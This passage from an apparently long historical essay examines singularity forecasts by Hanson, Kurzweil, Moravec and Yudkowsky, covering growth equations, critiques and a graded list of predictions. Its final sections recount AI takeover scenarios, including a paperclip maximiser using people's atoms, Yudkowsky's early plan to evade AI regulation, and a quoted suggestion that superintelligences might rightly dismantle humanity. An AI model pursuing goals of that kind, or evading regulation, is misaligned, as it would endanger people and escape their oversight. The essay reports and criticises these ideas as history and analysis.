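Another member, Doug Bailey, suggested a model in which growth itself improves technology, and Hanson agreed that this would be interesting to try. A version of his paper that thanks Bailey for helpful discussions includes a simple case in which people get better at making things the more they make. In this case, reducing the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there was no steady growth rate at all. Hanson based his main argument on the more cautious model so that nobody could accuse him of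 having "cooked" the speed-up. Later work by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek supports his emphasis on production. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research alone might not.

The paper's one dated prediction has failed. Hanson mentioned that a projection of past growth gave a median date of about 2025, with large uncertainties, for the world economy to start doubling every one or two years. By December 2026 it was growing far more slowly than that. The date came from his work on growth modes, so its failure is little evidence about what would happen if machines could replace most workers.

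Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had left out the most important possibilities. The same computing power could run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones, and Yudkowsky expected additional copies to help least. A hundred people can't do in a year what ten can do in ten years, because some work has to happen in sequence. He thought that better design would matter most, and that growth curves recorded when all researchers were human would not hold once researchers could improve their own minds.

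In posts from 2008, Hanson answered that it is easy to invent new theories about unfamiliar things, and that people should prefer ideas that have worked in familiar cases. This is fair, since Yudkowsky offered his ranking of the four possibilities as an informal judgement. But Yudkowsky's warning about old curves is a serious objection to the growth modes, which are only a pattern in past data. It is a weaker objection to the machine-intelligence model, which specifies a cause. If machines also became faster or better designed, growth would probably be higher than Hanson calculated, and he had offered his figures as conservative.

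## Kurzweil: the law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had developed the first program able to read print in any ordinary typeface, made the broadest and best-known forecast of acceleration. He saw one smooth acceleration from the first living cells to the computer, whereas Hanson divided economic history into a few steady growth modes with jumps between them. Kurzweil expected computing, genetics, nanotechnology and AI to speed each other up until the change looked like a break in history.

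### Tools that build better tools

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies better methods for the next. DNA gave living things a record of what had worked. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and our species only hundreds of thousands. People then made tools and used each generation of tools to make the next. The first computer designers drew their circuits on paper, but later designers could leave much of the detail to a computer.

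Each method improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Growth continues because another method takes over. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) gave the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers in the 1950s made smaller and smaller until they could no longer keep a vacuum inside. By about 1960 transistors already had a market in portable radios and were ready to replace the tubes. He counted five methods of computing since the United States census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow.

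His best example of why this matters is the human genome. Kurzweil (2005) recalled in *The Singularity Is Near* that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of it, so many of them expected the planned fifteen-year project to take a century. But if the amount read doubles every year, reading the whole genome takes only about thirteen years, and the project did finish on time.

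The succession of methods shows how growth can outlast any one of them, but it doesn't show that a successor will always be ready. Jet engines replaced propellers, but nothing has since made ordinary airliners much faster. Kurzweil's five methods all came from computing, the industry where the pattern has worked best.

### Two levels of growth

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book, Kurzweil wrote the feedback as equations. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and the c's are constants:

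V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

More knowledge makes computers better, and better computers produce knowledge faster. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂·W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

Kurzweil's data suggested something faster. He had plotted 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century, and found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001. He explained the change by money. As computers improve, people spend more on them, so he added total spending, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially:

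N = c₃·e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂·N·V = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is

W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth. (In the 2001 essay he had printed a solution with t² in the exponent, which grows faster than an exponential but more slowly than a double one.)

He also fitted a curve directly to the twentieth-century data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

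log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

By this formula, $1,000 bought about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and less than eleven months in 2025.

Kurzweil's equations explain these data less well than they seem to. They make the growth rate of computing power proportional to spending. The fitted growth rate rose 3.4-fold over the century, so spending should have too. But by Hanson's figures the world economy grew 37-fold in that time, and spending on computing grew far more, from almost nothing to about a trillion dollars a year by Kurzweil's own estimate. Each dollar must therefore have produced much less improvement in 2000 than in 1900. Kurzweil's equations leave out this diminishing return, which Thorstad later stressed.

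### Why he rejected infinity

Moravec had reached a more extreme result with similar equations. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that V = e^W. While a constant number of people do the research without help, knowledge grows steadily. With suitable units, dW/dt = 1 and V = e^t, an ordinary Moore's law. Once computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

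dW/dt = V = e^W

With W = 0 at t = 0, the solution is W = −ln(1 − t) and V = 1/(1 − t), so both become infinite at t = 1. If speed doubled every two years under human researchers, one unit of time would be about 2.9 years, and Moravec's computers would go from matching the human research effort to infinite speed in that time.

In 2003 Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec discussed how strong the feedback had to be to produce an infinity. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote that he was surprised to find an exponent of 2 was enough. He then solved the general case:

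dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at the start

x = (n/(n − t))^n

This becomes infinite at t = n, which means t = 1 for an exponent of 2 and t = 100 for an exponent of 1.01. It is von Foerster's population equation with n in place of his k.

Kurzweil accepted the mathematics and included it in his appendix, but he didn't believe that this was how knowledge grows. He gave two reasons. Infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with apparently finite matter and energy, and the data matched a double exponential. He proposed

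dW/dt = W + W·ln W

which has the solution W = exp(e^t − 1) if W starts at 1. (He printed exp(e^t), which is too large by a constant factor.) The extra term, W·ln W, came from an analogy with networks. The engineer Bob Metcalfe had suggested that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this too high. If the internet doubled in size, it would become more valuable to him, but not twice as valuable. He put the value to each user at log n and the total at n·log n.

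The result depends heavily on this analogy, since replacing n·log n with Metcalfe's n² would make the equation produce an infinity. Kurzweil also called his assumption that V is proportional to W conservative, because inventions usually multiply each other's effects. Taken literally, that remark leads to Moravec's V = e^W, which also produces an infinity. Historical data can't settle whether growth is double exponential or hyperbolic, because the two curves can stay close together for a long time. Finite resources rule out both an infinity and an endless double exponential. Kurzweil accepted this, but expected the limits to matter only after the twenty-first century.

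Kurzweil used the word "singularity" for a stretch of the curve so steep that people without enhanced minds would experience it as a break. Growth would remain finite, so it is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. He wrote in 2005 that technology was just reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no knee, because the place where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph, and a graph drawn in 1905 could have shown the bend in that year.

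### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade, so that it is twice the 2000 rate in 2010, four times in 2020 and 1,024 times in 2100. If each decade counts at the rate it ends with, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

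Using each decade's starting rate gives half as much. Since the rate would rise throughout each decade, the total would fall between the two figures.

| Rate used for each decade | Progress 1900–2000 (years at the 2000 rate) | Progress 2000–2100 (years at the 2000 rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rate | 20 | 20,460 |
| Smoothly rising rate | 14 | 14,800 |
| Opening rate | 10 | 10,230 |

Kurzweil's figure of 20 years of progress for the whole twentieth century, in the 2005 book, also matches a count that uses each decade's closing rate. The same method gives his claim that the next century's worth of progress would take only 25 years, since the first two decades contribute 20 and 40 years of progress and the following five years contribute another 40. With a smoothly rising rate, it would take 30 years. By either method, the twenty-first century would see about a thousand times as much progress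 as the twentieth.

Others have misread the claim. Long Now's *Ray Kurzweil*, a summary of one of his talks, says the next hundred years will bring changes equivalent to "the last 20,000 years". That is far less than Kurzweil claimed, because on his account nearly all past progress happened in the twentieth century and amounts to about 20 years at the 2000 rate. The historian Michael Bess made a different mistake in *Appendix L*. Kurzweil had written that the next 20 years' worth of progress would take fourteen years and the same amount again only seven. Bess assumed that the intervals would keep halving and called the result absurd. Such intervals would indeed add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But progress stays finite if its rate doubles every decade. The third interval would then last about four and a half years and the fourth almost three and a half.

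A stronger objection is that nobody knows what a year of progress is. CITP's *How Much Progress?* takes it to mean an advance in human knowledge, understanding or well-being. Doubling every decade then implies that people made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before 1992, which the piece says cannot be right. Kurzweil could hardly avoid this result by assuming a longer doubling time in the past, because his rate for 1900 is already only a thousandth of his rate for 2000. Earlier centuries therefore add very little unless progress was once faster than he believed.

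Kurzweil counted "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, and noted that new ones now spread in years instead of centuries. But how fast something spreads is a poor measure of its importance. A phone app can reach a quarter of the population much faster than electricity did, yet change their lives much less. A claim that progress as a whole will grow a thousandfold is also vague, because progress, unlike computing power per dollar, has no unit of measurement.

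One version of the claim can now be checked. In a 2001 talk, reprinted in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), Kurzweil predicted that the next 25 years would bring four times as much progress as the whole twentieth century. That century brought aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power, television, the contraceptive pill and the computer. The years since 2001 have brought smartphones, gene editing, mRNA vaccines and capable AI. Someone who cares mainly about computing could argue that he was right, but the prediction is very hard to defend in other fields.

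### AI as a point on the curve

Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, which means holding a conversation in text so well that judges can't tell it from a person. He put the singularity in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the second date as an extrapolation of hardware combined with a guess about how much machine computation would transform society. The calculation runs:

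1. All human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second (10¹⁰ people at 10¹⁶ each).
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. If the world spends $10¹² a year on computing, each year's new machines will perform 10³⁵, a billion times as many as all human brains.

The factor of a billion is arbitrary, but the date doesn't depend on it much. Computing power would be doubling about every eight months by then, so choosing a million instead would bring the singularity forward by only about seven years. Kurzweil's formula reaches the second step in 2049, four years after his date.

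Like Moravec, he knew that hardware was not enough. He expected the software to come from copying the brain, using increasingly detailed scans and eventually "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells that would travel through its capillaries. He argued that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complicated, because the human genome, once compressed, takes up only about 23 million bytes.

Kurzweil thought that a machine that reached the human level would necessarily go far beyond it, because machines are faster and can copy what they learn. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent and a thousand times as fast as today's, who would make themselves more intelligent still. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but in Kurzweil's forecast it is a late part of an acceleration that began with life. His equations don't include human researchers, and they don't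 change when machines match people. In them, knowledge grows in proportion to computing power even in 1900. Moravec's equations of 1999, by contrast, describe an AI takeoff, because growth changes abruptly when computers take over research.

Kurzweil also expected the change to be gradual. In the 2001 talk he said it would come from thousands of small steps, each the next generation of some company's products, and not from one laboratory building a human-level mind. Vinge listed *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 as an example of a soft takeoff, one that lasts years.

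Kurzweil expected human and machine minds to merge. Nanobots would connect people's brains to machines, and most human thinking would come to take place outside biology. For people who declined, the superhuman intelligences would be "transcendent servants" that met their every need with a trivial part of their power. He also wrote that the singularity would increase people's ability to act on their destructive impulses. Much of his optimism depends on the merger keeping pace with the machines, which it hasn't done so far. AI systems already do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, but nobody has built a nanobot that can enter a brain and read its connections.

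### Milestones, and the line they make

Kurzweil plotted major events in the history of life and technology to show that acceleration is much older than computers. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. The points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer.

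Critics suspect that the line comes from the choice of events. People know recent history in more detail, so they list the Web and the personal computer separately but treat millions of years of early evolution as one event. Kurzweil replied that his selection didn't matter, because he got the same line from fifteen lists, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis had grouped the events on thirteen lists into 28 milestones, which also fell on the same line.

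This reply addresses the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit himself, but not the charge of bias towards the recent past, since everyone who compiled a list would share that bias. Two of the fifteen lists are also Modis's own, so the lists may not all be independent.

Taken literally, the line also implies that progress became infinitely fast at about the time Kurzweil drew it. The gap between the first life and complex cells is about half the time from the first life to the present, and the gap between the personal computer and the Web is about half the time from the personal computer to 2005. If every gap is half of the time remaining, infinitely many events fit in before the present. Such growth would be hyperbolic, a pattern Kurzweil rejected for computing, and it does not support his date of 2045 for the singularity. A historian in 1900 who also remembered recent events best would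 have drawn a similar line ending in 1900.

### How long before the curve levels off?

Modis became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes their dispute. Modis holds that anything growing under competition meets natural limits, so an S-curve describes it better than an exponential. He argues that the acceleration Kurzweil sees may be the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

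That is a large disagreement, and data from the early part of a curve can't settle it. The simplest S-curve has the form

x = L/(1 + e^(−kt))

where L is the ceiling. While x is small, this is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(kt). Even when x has reached a tenth of the ceiling, it is only 10 percent below the exponential. A forecaster with rough data would notice nothing, although x can grow only tenfold more.

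But Modis can't identify the ceiling from early data any better than Kurzweil can rule one out. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini report that it is now about 92 percent in the United States and still rising. This is a single case, and Modis had presented the figure as notional, but it is telling because a ceiling should be easier to estimate for a share of a population, which can't exceed 100 percent, than for technology as a whole.

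### Quiggin: fast computers in a slow economy

The Australian economist John Quiggin accepted Kurzweil's evidence about computers but doubted almost everything else. He reviewed the book in 2005 and republished the review as John Q (2012), *Singularity review repost*, and Quiggin (2026), *The Singularity has been postponed*. To show how little else had sped up, he noted that his copy had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. He added that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that a haircut took as long as it had a century before. He thought recent biotechnology had produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the Pill, and that much of what people called nanotechnology was ordinary electronics with smaller parts.

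Kurzweil responds to such examples by arguing that new technologies will make the old limits irrelevant, so that slow cars, for instance, won't matter to someone who can send a copy of their mind at the speed of light. Quiggin found this unconvincing. The argument is circular, because it uses the forecast to explain away the evidence against it.

Quiggin's most useful contribution is an argument about whether cheap computing can speed up the rest of the economy. It depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the elasticity is ε, spending on computing is proportional to

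price^(1 − ε)

If the price of computing falls a thousandfold in twenty years and ε = 1.2, spending on computing rises fourfold. Computing then takes over a growing share of the economy, and that share improves at the pace of Moore's law. Quiggin gave the example of communications, where productivity growth had been 4 or 5 percent a year for decades and then jumped to about 70 percent around 1990. If ε = 0.8, spending falls to a quarter. Computing becomes almost free, and the economy is left with the things that computers don't improve. Growth continues at about 3 percent a year only if ε stays very close to 1.

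He thought the elasticity was slightly above 1, so he would not rule out a period of extremely fast growth. This would be broad acceleration without an AI takeoff, because computers would only have to become useful for more kinds of work. He added that the elasticity might stay near 1 because steady improvement in weather forecasting and many other problems requires exponentially more computing.

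Readers of the 2012 version added two facts that count against Kurzweil. The economist J. W. Mason pointed out that the value of all computers in the United States, at current prices, rose only 3 percent between 2001 and 2011, while the value of all business equipment and software rose 39 percent. He concluded that computing was becoming a free good and that there would be no singularity. John Mashey, a computer designer, noted that processor speeds had stayed at about 3 billion cycles per second since 2002. Kurzweil had counted on smaller transistors being faster as well as more numerous, but the gain in speed had nearly stopped before his book appeared.

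Mason's conclusion was premature. Companies have since found a use for enormous amounts of computing in AI, and their spending on it has risen steeply, as one would expect if the elasticity had moved above 1. Quiggin's subtitle for the 2026 version compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. The comparison fits many forecasters but not Kurzweil, who predicted in 2005 that the singularity would come in 2045 and has not moved the date.

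### Is any of it inevitable?

Kurzweil thought nobody could stop this process. In the 2001 talk he compared ethical debates to stones in a stream, because the water runs around them. He argued that a computer company that stopped improving its products would go out of business, and that no one would tell cancer patients that research had ended because terrorists might misuse it. In his appendix he added that even the Great Depression was only a weak cycle on top of exponential growth.

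Fisher and Severini object that Kurzweil treats a past pattern as a law of history. They note that he described the spread of order as the purpose of technological change and the singularity as our destiny. In their view, the disagreement between believers and sceptics is mostly philosophical and concerns whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles it meets. They cite a finding that research productivity has been halving about every thirteen years. They also think the belief in inevitability is partly self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that expect someone to build advanced AI will race to be first.

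Kurzweil quoted Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". Chipmakers knew how fast their rivals planned to improve and invested enough to keep up. The smooth curve is good evidence that the growth of computing could survive wars and recessions, but not that it would have continued if companies had stopped paying for it.

However, someone can expect human-level AI soon without also arguing that technology will keep growing exponentially, which Fisher and Severini say is necessary. Kurzweil made that argument, but Good didn't. Advances since Fisher and Severini's article have also made the question of whether machines can do intellectual work much less philosophical.

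### How the predictions turned out

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for other people to grade them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009, judging 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total.

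Independent judges were harsher. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to assess them. The volunteers rated somewhat less than half of the statements true or weakly true, and about the same number false or weakly false. When he repeated the exercise in 2020 with roughly a hundred statements about 2019, volunteers rated more than half plainly false.

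Some of the difference comes from vague wording, which a forecaster will tend to read in his own favour. Kurzweil also counted predictions that came true a year or two late as essentially correct. Still, getting nearly half of so many specific predictions right over ten years is respectable. The drop in accuracy for 2019 is more damaging to his theory, because he had warned that people who ignore exponential growth expect too little in the long run, yet his own longer forecasts mostly failed because he expected too much.

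His later predictions show a similar pattern:

| Forecast | Date given | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer performing 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (2001) | By 2010 | Two or three years late |
| 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 (2005) | About 2023 | Not yet |
| Computers that read and understand documents (2001) | 2010s | True, a few years late |
| Life expectancy rising by more than a year every year (2001) | About 2011 | Failed |
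| Drugs that let people eat freely without gaining weight (2003) | 2008 to 2013 | Failed; the effective drugs of the 2020s mainly reduce appetite |
| Nanobots that scan the brain from inside (2001) | By 2030 | Open, but very unlikely |
| A machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Open under strict rules; AI systems already fool many judges in short conversations |
| Singularity | 2045 | Open |

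The hardware result is the most direct test of his law. By the figures given earlier for graphics cards, $1,000 bought about 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2025. His formula gives that level for 2016 or 2017 and 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, about 500 times the actual figure. He allowed for the cheaper, less precise calculations that neural networks use, and counting those narrows the gap without closing it. Computing per dollar has continued to grow exponentially, but the second level of growth, in which doubling times keep shrinking, has not. For supercomputers, the doubling time averaged about 20 months between 1997 and 2020, while his curve required it to fall from 15 months to 11.

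In 2024 Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He kept the law of accelerating returns and his predictions of human-level AI by 2029, the singularity in 2045 and the merger of people with machines, which he still expected nanobots to make possible in the 2030s. Most AI researchers thought the 2029 date was far too early when he first gave it, but many now find it plausible. If it proves right, the growth in computing per dollar that he projected will be only part of the reason. Companies also made up for slower progress in hardware by spending much more on it, and researchers found training methods that didn't require a map of the brain.

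## Yudkowsky: from hastening the singularity to warning about AI

Kurzweil kept much the same hopeful forecast for decades, but Eliezer Yudkowsky gave up his early optimism. He came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, as a teenager, and spent the next few years trying to bring one about as soon as possible. By 2003 he thought his plans would have been fatal if they had worked. He still expected machines to become far more intelligent than people, but no longer believed that greater intelligence would make them good.

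### Infinity in four years

In November 1996 Yudkowsky sent the Extropians' email list an argument that runs:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. That means two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are programs as able as people, running on the computers they design, it means two years as the programs experience them.
3. Once the computers are twice as fast, the programs do two years' work in one calendar year. The next doubling therefore takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

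The doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, so computing power becomes infinite four years after the programs reach human ability. The tenth doubling would end a day and a half before that point. Moravec's 1999 equations are a continuous version of the same argument, in which the researchers speed up along with the computers instead of waiting for each doubling to finish.

Hanson objected that computing power is not the same thing as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that each doubling would take two years of the programs' own time. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated the first objection by claiming that speed alone was enough. The second is harder to answer, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the time it takes to build factories and test equipment. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, replied to Yudkowsky that computing power was not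 doubling every two years, because memory was hardly getting faster and the whole field was close to saturation. Supercomputers became about a million times as fast over the next quarter of a century.

When Hanson quoted the argument again in September 1998, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback and that it "does not describe a plausible situation". He said nobody had justified an endless series of doublings, or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He thought the real course would be faster, because the illustration left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in intelligence. The blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) was still quoting the illustration seven years later in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

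Yudkowsky defended a more general claim, that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and that such feedback "vastly speeds things up". But positive feedback can produce either slow exponential growth, as in a savings account, or an explosion, depending on how strong it is, and he had not estimated its strength. He was more careful ten years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018. He didn't expect the older computers to slow their progress to the 1998 rate, or the newer ones to make it ten times as fast.

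In 1998 he was also extremely confident in himself. He thought he could build an AI within five years that surpassed people at science and technology, if he had a computer as powerful as a brain and the help of a Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. With a substantial part of the internet of the time instead, he thought the work might take ten years. He had no working system to support these estimates. He relied on Drexler for the claim that very fast computers would exist, and offered to reassure Drexler about the software in return, an arrangement that could leave the forecast as a whole unchecked.

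### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target date for superhuman AI, though he preferred 2005. He wanted to build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person at first but able to redesign itself repeatedly until it surpassed people. Volunteers would develop the basic design in the open, as they had developed the operating system Linux. Companies would use the design to make programming cheaper, and a non-profit institute would pay for the final stage. He expected opposition and wanted his supporters to be ready to fight or evade AI regulation. If necessary, the project could move to Australia or China.

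He was in a hurry because he was afraid of nanotechnology, as he explained in a series of essays from 2008 that the website Read the Sequences reprints. According to *Raised in Technophilia*, he argued in 1997 or 1998 with people who thought it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons. He pointed out that even a wall of diamond doesn't stop a nuclear bomb, and realised for the first time that all intelligent life on Earth could be at risk. He concluded that AI had to come before nanotechnology. He later noticed that he had already been planning to build AI as fast as possible and had only found a new reason for it.

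The forecast behind the deadline was wrong, since nobody had nanotechnological weapons by 2010 or has them now, and the race that justified the hurry never took place. Yudkowsky was right that programming would be a natural field for AI. But he thought a mind would need a huge amount of brilliant original programming, and rejected the view that it might take only "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". The systems that now write software fit the view he rejected much better than his own.

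### Why he thought a superintelligence would be good

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology and who works to do so. He had two reasons for thinking it desirable.

The simpler one came from his own experience. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls working out his own code of ethics by thinking hard. When people told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being good, he thought they were in denial and suggested they try explaining a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee. More intelligence seemed to him to bring better morals, so a superintelligence would have the best morals of all.

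In 1997 he added an argument that he considered close to a proof. He reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Either life has some meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none.
2. If it has none, all outcomes are worth the same, and it makes no difference what anyone does.
3. Only the case in which life has meaning should therefore affect a decision.
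4. People have argued about that meaning for 2,500 years without settling it, so they need a superintelligence to find out.
5. Building a superintelligence is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is.

If p is the probability that life has meaning, step 3 amounts to this:

value of an action = p × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − p) × 0

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action to choose. Yudkowsky also thought this answered people who worried that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. In his view, they were claiming either that doing so would be right, or that nothing was right or wrong, in which case there was nothing to object to.

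The arithmetic is correct, but the two cases don't cover every possibility. Many things, including staying alive, can matter to people even if no argument would make them matter to every possible mind. A superintelligence would then have no reason to care about them unless somebody had built it to. Yudkowsky later explained that he had assumed, without noticing, that whatever people mean by "right" must compel any mind. Because he thought he had dealt with the awkward case, he saw no need to define intelligence or morality precisely.

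### From a fallback to the main problem

Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in July 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalls that his doubts began when he considered that Brian Atkins, the institute's first funder, would probably prefer not to die even if life turned out to be meaningless. Yudkowsky didn't want to take Atkins's money for a project that ignored this wish. He also saw that people with such preferences would have a reason to support a rival project that respected them. So he began to ask how a programmer could give an AI a morality to fall back on if it found none by pure logic.

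Yudkowsky called the result Friendly AI, meaning AI designed so that its goals stay good for people. McCullagh (April 2001) reported in the Wired article *Making HAL Your Pal* that the 21-year-old researcher had spent eight months writing an essay on it. The essay, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, separated the question of how to create a mind from whether that mind would benefit the world. It also described how an AI's psychology was likely to differ from a person's.

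At first this changed his plans very little. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he writes that before 2000 he had wanted "any superintelligence, as fast as possible". By 2001 he had given up the open project but still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. Because he treated Friendly AI as insurance against an unlikely event, he could admit a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, then 20 percent, without having to reconsider the whole plan.

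Yudkowsky reconsidered in late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He asked what his 1997 proposals would have done, and decided that he had to stop and admit he didn't know how to build a safe AI. He gave several reasons for taking so long. Among people trying to build AI, anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost status. He had worried more that a careless rival would finish first than that he might make a fatal mistake himself. He had also believed that the future as a whole could not be lost, much as some teenagers don't really believe that a car crash can kill them.

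He wrote these accounts six years or more after the events, and in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he warns that memory is unreliable and that he found his old writing too painful to reread. Documents from the time mostly match his accounts. He remembers having assumed that progress towards superintelligence carried no danger, but *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he last revised in April 2001, mentions the possibility that superintelligences would have no reason to like people and would break them up "into spare atoms". He then suggests that the superintelligences might be right to do it. He had seen the danger, at least by that revision, but had not yet accepted it as a reason to stop. The date of his final change of mind is also uncertain, since Yudkowsky and Ruby put it in 2003 in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*.

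### Intelligence without good intentions

Yudkowsky's forecast became a warning when he concluded that greater intelligence doesn't by itself bring good goals. A program might choose its actions by predicting what each would lead to and scoring the results. If it were more intelligent, it would predict better and consider more possibilities, so it would find actions with higher scores, but the same kinds of results would score highly. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the program will use the same search to find moves that help it lose.

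The earlier plan and the later warning therefore share nearly all their assumptions, including that machines will far surpass people and that the machines' goals will then largely decide what happens. They differ on whether intelligence brings goodness. Someone who thinks it does should build such a machine quickly, because people die during every year of delay, while someone who thinks it doesn't should not build one before knowing how to give it good goals. Neither conclusion depends on a growth curve. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that a very fast takeoff is "not necessarily a bad thing, nor inevitably a good one", since the outcome depends on the AI's goals. But a faster takeoff makes any mistake worse because it leaves less time to correct it.

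Others had seen the danger much earlier. As early as 1959, Good wanted to give machines the aim of serving people, which is the central idea of Friendly AI, but he didn't say how. In 1993 Vinge denied that such a machine would be humanity's tool, but he based his fears mostly on how people treat animals and on competition that would favour machines without safety rules. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require machines to be hostile to people or hold them in contempt. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a use for metal, energy and eventually the atoms in people. Unlike Good and Vinge, he also made the choice of goals a research problem in its own right.

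Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully understands what is right will want to do it, but this could justify Yudkowsky's original plan only if it held for every kind of machine someone might build, not just for people. A better objection is that engineers try to make something useful and test it, rather than picking an AI's goals at random. Ben Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, agreed that advanced AI was risky but complained that he had found no clear argument for the institute's much stronger view that it would almost certainly be fatal unless someone first solved the problem of Friendly AI. The separation of intelligence from goals doesn't supply that argument, because it shows only that an intelligent machine could have bad goals, not how likely a careful developer is to produce one.

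Two other critics accepted much of the danger but doubted the remedy. Bill Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected that the institute neglected politics. Yudkowsky had written that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and that they were unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the researchers best able to handle the problem. His own account of his career weakens the second argument, since he counted himself among the most able researchers and had spent years on plans that he later thought would have been fatal.

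Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made a more practical objection in a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He expected working out Friendly AI to take longer than building the first powerful AI. A group that insisted on solving the problem first would probably lose the race, and its work would then make no difference. He also thought that nobody could solve the problem without a particular design to study, and preferred to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible. One reply was that if Legg was right about the race, "we're all doomed". Events have supported Legg's prediction, since companies built very capable AI systems without a theory of the kind Yudkowsky wanted. That doesn't make those systems safe or show whether Legg's approach of making them safer along the way will be enough.

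### Joy and Bostrom

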